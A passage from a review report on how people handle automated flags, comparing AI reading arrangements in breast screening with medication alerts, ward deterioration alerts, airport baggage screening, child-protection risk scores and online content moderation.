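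Programmes can test how readers respond to false alarms without seeded cases, because routine work produces plenty of false alarms (994 in the invented example of 10,000 cases). Programmes could soon tell from readers' decisions on routine flagged mammograms whether training had led to more needless recalls, although confirming that the cleared women had no cancer would take time.

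## Reading order, second review and arbitration in medical imaging

A screening service can change how flags are handled without training anyone, by choosing when readers see the tool's output, which cases are reviewed again, and by whom. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, because many programmes already have two readers and a way to settle their disagreements, so a tool can be added at several points.

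### Where the tool enters the process

If the tool's output is on the screen from the start, it can direct the reader's search, which may help or harm the reading. If the output appears only after the reader has recorded an opinion, the reader has searched the image unaided but can still change that opinion.

A service can also use AI as a reader. When AI replaces the second human reader, arbitrators settle its disagreements with the first. No second person examines a mammogram that the first reader and the AI both clear. When AI is added as a third reader after two people, every woman still has two human readings, and a panel reviews what the AI flagged. AI can also score cases before anyone reads them, so that one person reads low-scoring cases and two people read high-scoring ones.

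These arrangements differ most in what can happen when AI doesn't flag a case. A reader who sees the AI output while reading may be falsely reassured. If AI is the second reader or sorts the cases, the case may not get a second human reading. Neither happens if AI only adds cases after two people have finished reading.

### Reading first and looking afterwards

Pesapane advises radiology residents to form their own reading before they open the AI output, as an easy way to avoid anchoring on someone else's answer. The Milan experiment he led, mentioned earlier and published in European Radiology in 2026, can be used to test that advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope, six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with an AI system's recommendations, and then with recommendations and heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the system. The researchers had secretly moved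 30% of the recommendations by one category. Radiologists saw some recommendations before making their own decision and others only afterwards, when they could still revise it.

The radiologists followed the AI's altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own judgment. When they saw it afterward, they gave up a correct first judgment for it in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

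The margin of error on that difference is at least ten percentage points either way, so reading first could still be useful. But the AI-second figure includes only radiologists who were right at first and changed their minds, while the AI-first figure probably also includes some who would have chosen the same wrong category without advice. Leaving out those radiologists would lower the AI-first rate, perhaps below the AI-second rate. The experiment therefore doesn't really support the idea that reading first stops wrong advice from changing decisions.

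Reading first may still help in another way, by guaranteeing an unaided search. This matters most when the lack of a flag would have led the reader to stop searching early, as some of the eye-tracking evidence suggests it can. Reading first helps less once the reader has to choose between their own opinion and the AI's. The residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* recorded a first assessment before seeing the AI output. When they changed a category afterward, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted it more than their own judgment.

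A first reading is safer if a rule prevents the reader from withdrawing it, as the scoring did in Ciatto and colleagues' study. But with such a rule, the tool can no longer prevent needless recalls.

Heatmaps had a much larger effect than reading order in the Milan experiment. Biased decisions fell to 17.8% with heatmaps when the AI came first and to 17.2% when it came second. The adjusted odds ratios (0.56 and 0.61) suggest a smaller effect than the raw counts, which give an odds ratio of about 0.4. The heatmap session also always came last, so the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time.

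The way the researchers created the errors may also have made heatmaps look more useful than they are. If they altered the recommendations but not the heatmaps, a mismatch between the two could have revealed the error. When a system makes a real mistake, its recommendation and heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and may well agree. Pesapane himself warns residents that a heatmap shows where the system looked, not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

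Half of the mammograms showed cancer, all six readers came from one centre, and the AI was wrong far more often than a working system would be. A shift of one category also doesn't always change whether a woman needs further tests. The researchers therefore present their rates as evidence of the bias's direction and whether it can be reduced, not how often it occurs in screening.

### When two readers see the same output

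If both readers see the same AI output, its mistakes can sway them in the same direction, making the second reading less of a safeguard. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Swedish radiologists double-read a cancer-enriched set and held consensus discussions without AI, then did the same with AI at least six weeks later. With AI, sensitivity fell by about 6 percentage points and specificity rose by about 19. The readers were better overall at separating cancers from non-cancers with AI, but they missed more cancers despite the second reading and the discussion.

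The second reader may also see a colleague's opinion, or an AI system's instead. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review 220 women's mammograms, which either an AI system or another radiologist had already marked. The researchers randomly chose which marks each reviewer saw and whether to reveal their source. All marks appeared as identical boxes.

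Final decisions were less accurate after an AI first reading (correct for 80.8% of breasts) than after a human one (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. But when the first reading was wrong, reviewers had about twice the odds of correcting it if it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reading came from the AI or a human (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%).

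This extra scrutiny also led reviewers to dismiss 13 correct first opinions, apparently all from the AI. These dismissals are enough to account for the lower final sensitivity after an AI reading (85.2%, against 90.7% after a human one). The AI's errors may have been easier to recognise, so the result does not show that reviewers scrutinise a reading more closely because it comes from an AI. Reviewers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large harmless calcifications, but only 21% of those on harmless masses.

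### Arbitration rules and AI as the second reader

Local rules that services wrote for human readers also affect what happens to an AI system's flag. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared five NHS services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Three sent only disagreements to arbitration, between 2.7% and 3.9% of cases. The other two sent every case that either reader wanted to recall, which was 5.6% of cases at one and 12.1% at the other. At four of the five, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, so the two human readings were not fully independent.

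If AI becomes the second reader, a service that arbitrates only disagreements will recall a woman whenever the first reader and the AI both mark her mammogram for recall, even though no second person has looked at it. If the service arbitrates every proposed recall, another person will check the mammogram first.

Kelly and colleagues simulated this replacement with past records of 115,973 women. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Their totals imply that they counted each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, and on that basis total reading time fell by 32%.

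Kelly and colleagues estimated that detection rose by 17.7% to 20.2%, depending on the arbitration rule, but this appears to count cancers flagged in either opinion before any arbitrator ruled. In Warren and colleagues' study, which also used a Google system, arbitrators removed nearly all of a similar advantage. Kelly and colleagues' estimate is therefore better read as an upper limit on what a service would gain.

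*Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening*, a 2023 simulation, tested a way to reduce the extra arbitration that AI can cause as a second reader. The AI serves as the second reader only when it agrees with the first. If they disagree, a second person reads the mammogram and the usual process follows. Across 280,594 past cases, this design removed up to 87% of second human readings. It sent 2% of cases to arbitration, compared with 13% when AI acted as an ordinary second reader.

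Most of that reduction comes from sending the 35,199 disagreements to a second reader instead of to arbitration. Of these, 5,056 still go to arbitration afterwards. With a single arbitrator, people would do 40,255 readings after the first, up from 35,199. The design saves work compared with AI as an ordinary second reader only if arbitration takes longer than ordinary reading or needs several people, as it often does.

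This design is also unlikely to find many extra cancers. If the AI flags a mammogram that the first reader cleared, the flag only sends it to a second person and does not count towards the decision. Under human double reading, a second person would have looked at it anyway.

The simulation used second opinions that readers had given while working through ordinary lists. In the new arrangement, second readers would see only cases on which a colleague and the AI disagreed. They might expect more cancer and lower their threshold, or find that most of the AI's flags were false and start to dismiss them quickly. The researchers call for a study of this.

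### Adding AI after two human readers

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, which tested AI as an extra reader in live screening. Between February and October 2023, 10,889 women had the usual two human readings, with a third reader for disagreements. None of these readers saw the output of the AI system, Mia. If they decided not to recall a woman but Mia flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with up to three suspicious areas outlined.

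Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had cleared. The panel recalled 55 of them (4.1%) and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine screening. That is one extra cancer for every 122 reviews. Of the women the panel recalled, 20% had cancer, close to the centre's usual 21.9%.

Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, which means that one of the original readers had wanted to recall the woman and the third reader had decided against it. The AI's flag led to another review of these cases.

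The flag may not be the only reason the 11 cancers were found. The panel was larger and more experienced than the group that does an ordinary reading, and the researchers had told it to recall women with subtle changes as well as obvious ones. To separate the effect of the flag from the effect of another careful review, a panel would also have to review some unflagged mammograms under the same instructions, including ones that arbitrators had cleared.

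The panel's reasons for not recalling the other 1,290 women were mostly specific:

| Reason for not recalling | Share of women |
|---|---|
| No notable change since an earlier mammogram | 53.6% |
| The marked area looked benign | 30.2% |
| Calcium in a blood vessel | 7.0% |
| A scar or change from earlier surgery | 2.6% |
| No lesion visible | 2.4% |
| Earlier tests of the same area had found no cancer | 1.6% |

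The panel almost always saw something where Mia had placed its outline, and usually had an explanation for it. In over half of the cases, that explanation came from earlier images, which Mia had not used. A system that compared mammograms over time might avoid many of these flags.

### Review time and recalls

A member of the research team timed the panel with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Reviews | Women recalled | Cancers found |
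|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0 |

The panel finished 63% of its reviews within 30 seconds and recalled 0.8% of those women, compared with 16.7% after reviews of one to two minutes. The panel chose how long to spend on each case after it had started looking, and doubt about a case leads to both a longer review and a recall. Readers can recognise an old scar in seconds, whereas a doubtful area makes them compare views and discuss what they see. The difference in recall rates is therefore not evidence that longer reviews would find more cancer.

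Three of the seven women recalled after the shortest reviews had cancer, compared with two of the 19 recalled after one to two minutes. These numbers are too small to show that quick recalls are more accurate, but they are no evidence that longer deliberation improved the recalls.

Some of the quick dismissals may still have been mistakes. The panel cleared 841 women within 30 seconds, and the three-year follow-up that would reveal later cancers among them is not yet complete. Later cancers in this group would not prove that a longer review would have helped, because the signs may have been too faint to act on. To test whether more time helps, researchers would have to randomly assign a minimum review time to some flagged cases and compare the cancers found with and without it.

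Using a stricter threshold for Mia is a more practical way to reduce the panel's work. The extra reviews raised the recall rate by 11.3% and the total number of human readings by 6%. At a stricter setting, Mia would have sent the panel 896 cases instead of 1,345, and the panel would have made 45 recalls and found 10 of the 11 cancers. This estimate uses the panel's actual decisions, so it assumes only that the panel would have judged those cases the same way in a shorter list.

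### The third-reader study in Germany

Lehnen and colleagues also added AI to human double reading, but their panel judged the AI's flags at the same consensus meeting as the radiologists' own. Cases at that meeting rose by 61%, from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose by 22%, from 689 to 838. Cancers found rose from 105 to 115. There were about 15 extra recalls for each additional cancer found, three times as many as in Aberdeen.

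Aberdeen's results fit the earlier comparison of the German and Stockholm panels. Mia's flags led to nearly as many cancers being found (0.8 per 100), but the Aberdeen panel recalled only 4.1% of the women, close to Stockholm's rate and far below Germany's 17%. The services used different software and rules, but when an extra reader is added, a panel's threshold seems to affect the number of women recalled more than the number of cancers found.

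A smaller panel may be enough to review AI flags. Lehnen and colleagues describe a Hungarian study by Ng and colleagues in which detection rose by 7% when a single radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged.

The timing of the AI output also differed. In Aberdeen, the human decision was final before anyone saw the AI's, so nobody could drop a recall because the AI had not flagged the case. The German panel could see when the AI had not flagged something that a radiologist had, and may have dismissed some human findings for that reason. The researchers acknowledge that the score could have influenced the panel. For at least 13 cancers that the AI had missed, the panel recalled the women anyway. Four of these cancers were triple-negative, a type that tends to grow fast.

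Those 13 cancers also show what a service might lose if the AI replaced a reader. Lehnen and colleagues estimated that one radiologist plus AI would have found 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers, more than two radiologists found, with almost the same number of recalls (704). But this estimate comes from a simulation based on the average of ten readers, and it assumes that the readers and the panel would have made the same decisions with one reader fewer.

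### Fewer readings and an extra check

De Vries and colleagues combined both ideas in a simulation. In their main design, a second person reads a mammogram unless the first reader and Mia both clear it, and a panel still reviews the women whom only Mia flags for recall. Compared with ordinary double reading, this design found 10.4% more cancers with 0.8% fewer recalls. It required 31% fewer human readings if one person did each extra review, and 19% fewer if three people did.

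The panel found the 11 extra cancers in this estimate during live screening, but the reduction in readings is simulated. Without the extra panel, the design would cut readings by 37%, which implies that roughly three quarters of the women would have had only one human reader. None of the 106 routine cancers would have been lost, because none was caught only by a second reader after the first reader and Mia had both cleared the mammogram. With only 106 cancers, however, that result is compatible with a true loss of about 3%.

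The simulation also assumes that first readers would work as they did in the study, when they knew that a colleague would read every mammogram after them. If only software checked the cases they cleared, they might read more carefully, or they might rely on the software. De Vries and colleagues say they could not fully assess such changes, or whether a lighter workload would affect how well people read mammograms.

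### Sorting cases before anyone reads them

The results of the MASAI trial in Sweden don't depend on that assumption, because its radiologists worked in the new arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists could see the AI's output. Lehnen and colleagues say this was meant to create a "beneficial bias" in both directions.

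When the tool misses a cancer, its low score creates two risks, because it reassures the reader and also removes the second reader. If those risks outweighed the benefits, more women in the AI group should have had interval cancers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its aim of showing that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, calls the result a 12% reduction but quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was too small to show superiority.

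Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, radiologists with AI did 44% less screen reading and found 29% more cancers.

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many interval cancers appear afterwards. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If they had not fallen, sensitivity would still have reached about 78%.

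Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screen. Finding them early may still help some women, but others may have cancers that would never have caused harm. Lehnen and colleagues raise the same concern about the slow-growing cancers that only their AI found.

MASAI is the best evidence that a complete workflow can reduce reading without leaving many more cancers undetected. It doesn't show that readers handled the tool's misses well, because they may have overlooked more of the cancers that the AI scored low and caught more of those it scored high, leaving the total about the same. Researchers could check this by running the same AI on the control group's images and comparing interval cancers among women with low scores in each group. The trial covered only one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one round of screening.

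### The arrangements compared

The results below come from different tools, countries and measures, so they do not rank the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees the AI output, and when | Cases that only one person examines | Main result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown from the start | Each reader, while reading | Depends on the service | Readers followed 36.1% of altered recommendations | Reader study |
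| Shown after a first reading | Each reader, who can still revise | Depends on the service | Readers gave up a correct judgment in 33.9% of altered cases | Reader study |
| AI as second reader | Arbitrators | Those the first reader and AI both clear, and at some centres those both recall | Ordinary readings down 46%, arbitration readings up 60% (Kelly and colleagues) | Simulated |
| AI as supporting reader | Nobody in the simulation; disagreement leads to a second human reading | Those on which the first reader and AI agree, unless the centre arbitrates all recalls | Arbitration in 2% of cases instead of 13% | Simulated |
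| AI as extra reader | A panel, after both human readings | None | 11 extra cancers from 55 extra recalls (de Vries and colleagues); 10 from 149 (Lehnen and colleagues) | Live screening |
| AI as extra reader, with fewer second readings | A panel, for cases that only the AI would recall | Those the first reader and AI both clear | 10.4% more cancers, 19% to 31% fewer readings | Extra cancers live, savings simulated |
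| AI sorts cases | Each reader, while reading | Those with low or intermediate scores | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, against 1.76 | Randomised trial |

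## Review of flags on hospital wards, at airports, in child protection and online

Reviewers outside medical imaging can make the same errors, but they work at different speeds and with different information, and many never find out whether they were right. Researchers have also measured their errors less completely.

| Setting | What the tool flags | Who decides, and how quickly | What else they can consult | Whether they learn the true answer |
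|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | An order that may harm the patient | The prescriber, while placing the order | The patient and the medical record | Rarely |
| Hospital wards | A patient who may soon deteriorate | Ward staff, or remote nurses first, within hours | The record and, on the ward, the patient | Soon, but treatment may have changed the outcome |
| Airports | A possible weapon or explosive in a bag | A screener, within seconds | A search of the bag | At once for artificial threats, soon for searched bags, almost never for cleared bags |
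| Child protection | A family at high risk | A call worker, with time to check records | The call and public records | Partly, and mainly if someone investigates |
| Online services | Content or an account that may break the rules | Company staff, who can discuss difficult cases | The account's history | Seldom |

### Medication alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may display an alert about an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a list. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

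Prescribers should override false alarms, so a high override rate does not by itself show poor reviewing. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians therefore checked the overrides against guidelines and the patients' charts. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. In some appropriate overrides, the alert was correct, but the doctor chose to manage the risk another way, commonly by monitoring the patient.

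The two measures can differ widely, as Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing shows. The last column below combines their override rates with their judgments of whether the overrides were appropriate. It assumes that the overrides they checked were typical.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
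| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often. They were usually right to override the allergy alerts, but most of the kidney overrides were mistakes. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference. If it then switched off the alerts that doctors override most, it would lose the kidney alerts, most of which doctors should have followed.

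Judgments of whether overrides were appropriate vary so much between studies that they probably don't reflect prescribers' behaviour alone. In one study of intensive care, reviewers judged none of the overrides of interaction alerts appropriate, while in another they judged 82% appropriate. The alerts or the criteria must have differed. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, but the studies may still have applied different standards. The evidence on harm is more consistent. All five studies that looked for it reported more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

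### Repeated alerts and alert fatigue

Researchers often attribute wrong overrides to alert fatigue, a decline in people's response as alerts keep coming. There are two common explanations. People may receive too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest, or they may get used to a particular alert and stop paying attention. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations outside hospital wards, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records included about 1.3 million reminders, such as for vaccines and overdue tests, and 326,000 drug alerts.

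The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, which is evidence against the idea that clinicians simply get used to an alert. The drug alerts provided little evidence about what lowers acceptance, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had almost no room to fall.

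These results come from comparing clinicians, not from changing the number of alerts they received. A clinician who ignores a reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit, so low acceptance can cause repeats as well as result from them. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which does not fit a simple theory of overload. A health service could test the theory by suppressing repeats for a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and checking whether they accepted more of the remaining correct alerts.

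Evidence on whether clinicians override more alerts over time is mixed. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study of two large medical centres where clinicians overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The rise is small, and the alerts may have changed. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss those that could prevent harm.

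Clinicians continued to heed a more selective alert for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, and the published counts imply that they accepted about 96% when the patient had not. Clinicians were evidently weighing the alert against the patient's history. However, a patient who has tolerated a drug once may still be at risk from a longer course.

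Hospitals can also make an alert harder to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a tiered system in which 96.9% of mandatory alerts stopped the prescription, compared with 54.2% of warnings and 1% of reminders. These figures show how strongly the system enforced each type of alert, not how well prescribers recognised problems. Mandatory alerts made up less than 3% of all alerts. If a hospital made every alert mandatory, false alarms would block many sound prescriptions.

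### Deterioration alerts and remote nurses

Other hospital tools predict which patients on ordinary wards will soon need intensive care or die. An alert can go straight to the patient's nurse and doctor, who can examine the patient but are also busy with others. Or staff elsewhere can check the alert first and contact the ward only if they think it needs action.

Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care organisation, has remote nurses review automated alerts about patients at 21 hospitals in northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme, called Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, software uses vital signs, laboratory tests and medical history to estimate each patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours, and it raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%. A remote nurse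 reads the patient's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. The physician may move the patient to intensive care, change the treatment or ask for a palliative care consultation.

The rapid-response nurse has three hours to act on an alert and does so in over 90% of cases, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a page from AHRQ, the American government's health-care quality agency. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly 44 a day across all the hospitals. Kaiser removed the scores from ward staff's screens after a pilot in two hospitals. Escobar explains in Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) that the remote nurses spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

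Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert but the programme had not yet started. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients in the first group and 20.4% in the second died. After adjustment for illness, age and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

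The programme's sensitivity is 49%, so it misses about half of the patients who deteriorate, and the remote nurses don't review those patients. Ward staff could also have become less watchful if they assumed that the system would warn them. Among patients who never reached the alert threshold, however, the adjusted risk of death was 3% lower with the programme (confidence interval from 7% lower to 2% higher). This result gives some reassurance that the absence of alerts did not cause serious harm.

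The study doesn't isolate the value of remote review, because the comparison hospitals had no alerts. The programme also gave each hospital rapid-response nurses who had no other patients, along with standard procedures and better access to palliative care. The researchers randomised only the order of the first three hospitals, and they could not identify changes in treatment that would explain the lower mortality. They acknowledge that a wider change in the hospitals' culture may have been responsible. It is also impossible to tell from the death rates how many correct alerts the remote nurses dismissed.

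Alerts without remote screening have had mixed results. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which an automated warning score did not reduce deaths or intensive-care admissions, and nurses largely ignored it. They also cite a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues that sent alerts directly to a rapid-response team. Becker's Hospital Review's *Real-Time Alerts on Patient Deterioration Do Not Improve Patient Care* reports that 17.8% of patients in the trial were transferred to intensive care with alerts and 18.2% without. Patients in the alert group went home sooner but were no less likely to die.

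In a larger trial in Saudi Arabia, patients were significantly less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when wards screened electronically for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024). Arabi and colleagues randomised the order in which 45 wards at five hospitals began screening. NEJM Journal Watch reports that alerts went to the patient's nurse and physician, who had received training about them and had to acknowledge them. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that the trial included 60,055 patients and that alerts occurred for 14.6% of those in the screening group.

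The quality of the prediction may matter as much as who receives it. NEJM Journal Watch also describes a randomised trial in 74 hospital units of a warning system that analyses nurses' notes as they write them. Mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

Remote review is therefore a plausible way to reduce interruptions, but these studies don't show that it saves more lives than direct alerts. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign wards to receive alerts directly or through remote nurses, with the same prediction model and rapid-response staffing on every ward. They would also need to follow up patients whose alerts the remote nurses dismissed.

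### Artificial threats in baggage screening

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether each bag is harmless, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Colleagues usually test a suspicious bag for traces of explosives and search it by hand, so screeners can soon learn whether a suspicion was justified. But screeners get almost no feedback on misses from ordinary work, because nobody searches most of the bags they clear and bombs are so rare that a screener may never see a real one.

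Threat image projection software inserts an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener judges the bag without knowing that the threat is artificial. As soon as the screener responds, a message reveals the insertion and whether the screener caught it. The screener then has to judge the real bag without the artificial threat. Each insertion is a seeded case with immediate feedback, so the system can both measure how well screeners detect threats and train them to detect more.

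Screeners practise only on the kinds of threat in the system's image library, and they could learn to spot signs that an image has been altered. The system also needs careful design where screeners use automated detection, because if the software inserts threats after the detection tool has analysed the bag, the tool will never mark them. Screeners could then come to trust the tool too little, as mammogram readers could after seeing too many planted cases that the tool had missed.

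### Computer-based training and automated aids

Screeners also train away from the checkpoint, on computers that show X-ray images and test whether they can find threats. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, cite several studies showing that screeners need this training to reach a high standard and maintain it. One reason is that many objects look very different in an X-ray image than in real life, so a beginner may look directly at a prohibited item without recognising it.

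The largest study they describe followed 5,717 screeners for four years. Detection improved with the logarithm of training time, with large gains up to about 50 hours. On a logarithmic curve, going from 25 to 50 hours adds as much as going from 5 to 10. European rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, so a screener who did only the minimum would take about four years to reach 50 hours. Screeners also gain experience at work during that time, so training may not have caused all of the improvement.

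This training usually takes place without an automated aid, so screeners learn to recognise threats but not the tool's mistakes. Chavaillaz and colleagues tested how much an aid helps people with and without this expertise. Thirty certified screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to use an aid that could announce a possible weapon or draw a frame around it. These participants could also switch the aid off.

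The aid improved discrimination (d′) among the students but not among the screeners. With only 15 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit for screeners. The targets may also explain part of the result, because guns and knives have familiar shapes and certified screeners already know how they look in an X-ray image. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a study in which experts did perform better with automated detection of explosives, which are less familiar.

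The screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did, both when it flagged a weapon and when it reported none. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm their own decisions, while students used it as a guide. But the screeners' greater accuracy alone could produce this pattern. The aid was right on 75% of images and never missed a weapon, so all its reports of no weapon were correct. Most of its alerts were correct too. Skilled screeners would therefore agree with the aid more often than unskilled students even if both groups ignored it.

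Because the aid never missed a weapon, the experiment also can't show whether screeners overlook threats that a tool doesn't mark. The mammography evidence is most worrying for this kind of error. The experiment did include cases where the aid marked a harmless object in a bag that also contained a weapon, much as the London AI system sometimes marked healthy tissue in a woman who had cancer elsewhere.

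### Wrong risk scores in child protection

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how reviewers respond to a tool's errors in real work. Call workers there decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool estimates a high enough risk that the authorities will remove a child from home, it labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

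For a time, the tool calculated some scores from wrong data because some database queries returned zero instead of a family's actual history. The wrong scores were usually close to the right ones, but some differed greatly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers still responded to the family's underlying risk when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Cases that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. In these cases, a low score did not seem to reassure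 workers in the way that the lack of a mark reassured mammogram readers.

Workers showed less resistance to scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They evidently recognised some of the mistakes, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to act on them. But at lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable sign that workers corrected overestimates.

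Many of those cases had correct scores just below the threshold, and workers might have investigated about half of them anyway, so the 57% is not the share of cases in which the label misled workers. The more encouraging result has the same problem. The fault often hid a family's past contact with public services, so the cases with the largest underestimates may have involved families with long and worrying records. Workers might have investigated even more of them without the wrong score. To measure the score's effect, researchers would have had to show some workers the right score and others the wrong one for similar families, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say would be unethical.

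The correct score is also only what the tool would have shown without the fault, so it doesn't prove that a child was in danger. Investigation results provide a partial check. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. Reviewers therefore seem to have been responding to real problems, at least as the social workers judged them.

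De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons why workers could resist the tool's errors. First, workers had information from outside the tool. They knew what the caller had reported and could open the county's records, so when the tool counted a family's past referrals as zero, they could see the real number. Second, they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who start with the tool may never develop the same ability, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that training may have to teach them to use the other records.

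The kind of error mattered too. A worker can correct a missing record by looking it up, but if the tool had read the records correctly and misjudged what they meant for the child's future, the worker would have had no correct figure to find. Mammogram readers are usually closer to the second case because they and the tool examine the same image, unless they also have earlier mammograms that the tool has not used. Those earlier mammograms influenced many decisions in London and Aberdeen.

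### Flagged content and accounts

Online services also use software to find posts, conversations and accounts that may break their rules, and staff review some of what it flags. Measurements of these reviewers' accuracy are hard to find, partly because the right answer often depends on how a company interprets its rules. A biopsy can show whether a patient has cancer, but there may be no similar check on whether a violent story breaks the rules, so an accuracy rate may only measure how often reviewers agree with more senior ones. Some mistakes may also go unnoticed, because a harmful account that a reviewer clears may never be reviewed again, whereas a user who is wrongly banned may appeal.

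An OpenAI case shows that detecting a problem and deciding what to do about it are separate steps. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI confirmed it had identified the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". The company banned the account and considered referring it to the Canadian police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that the police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

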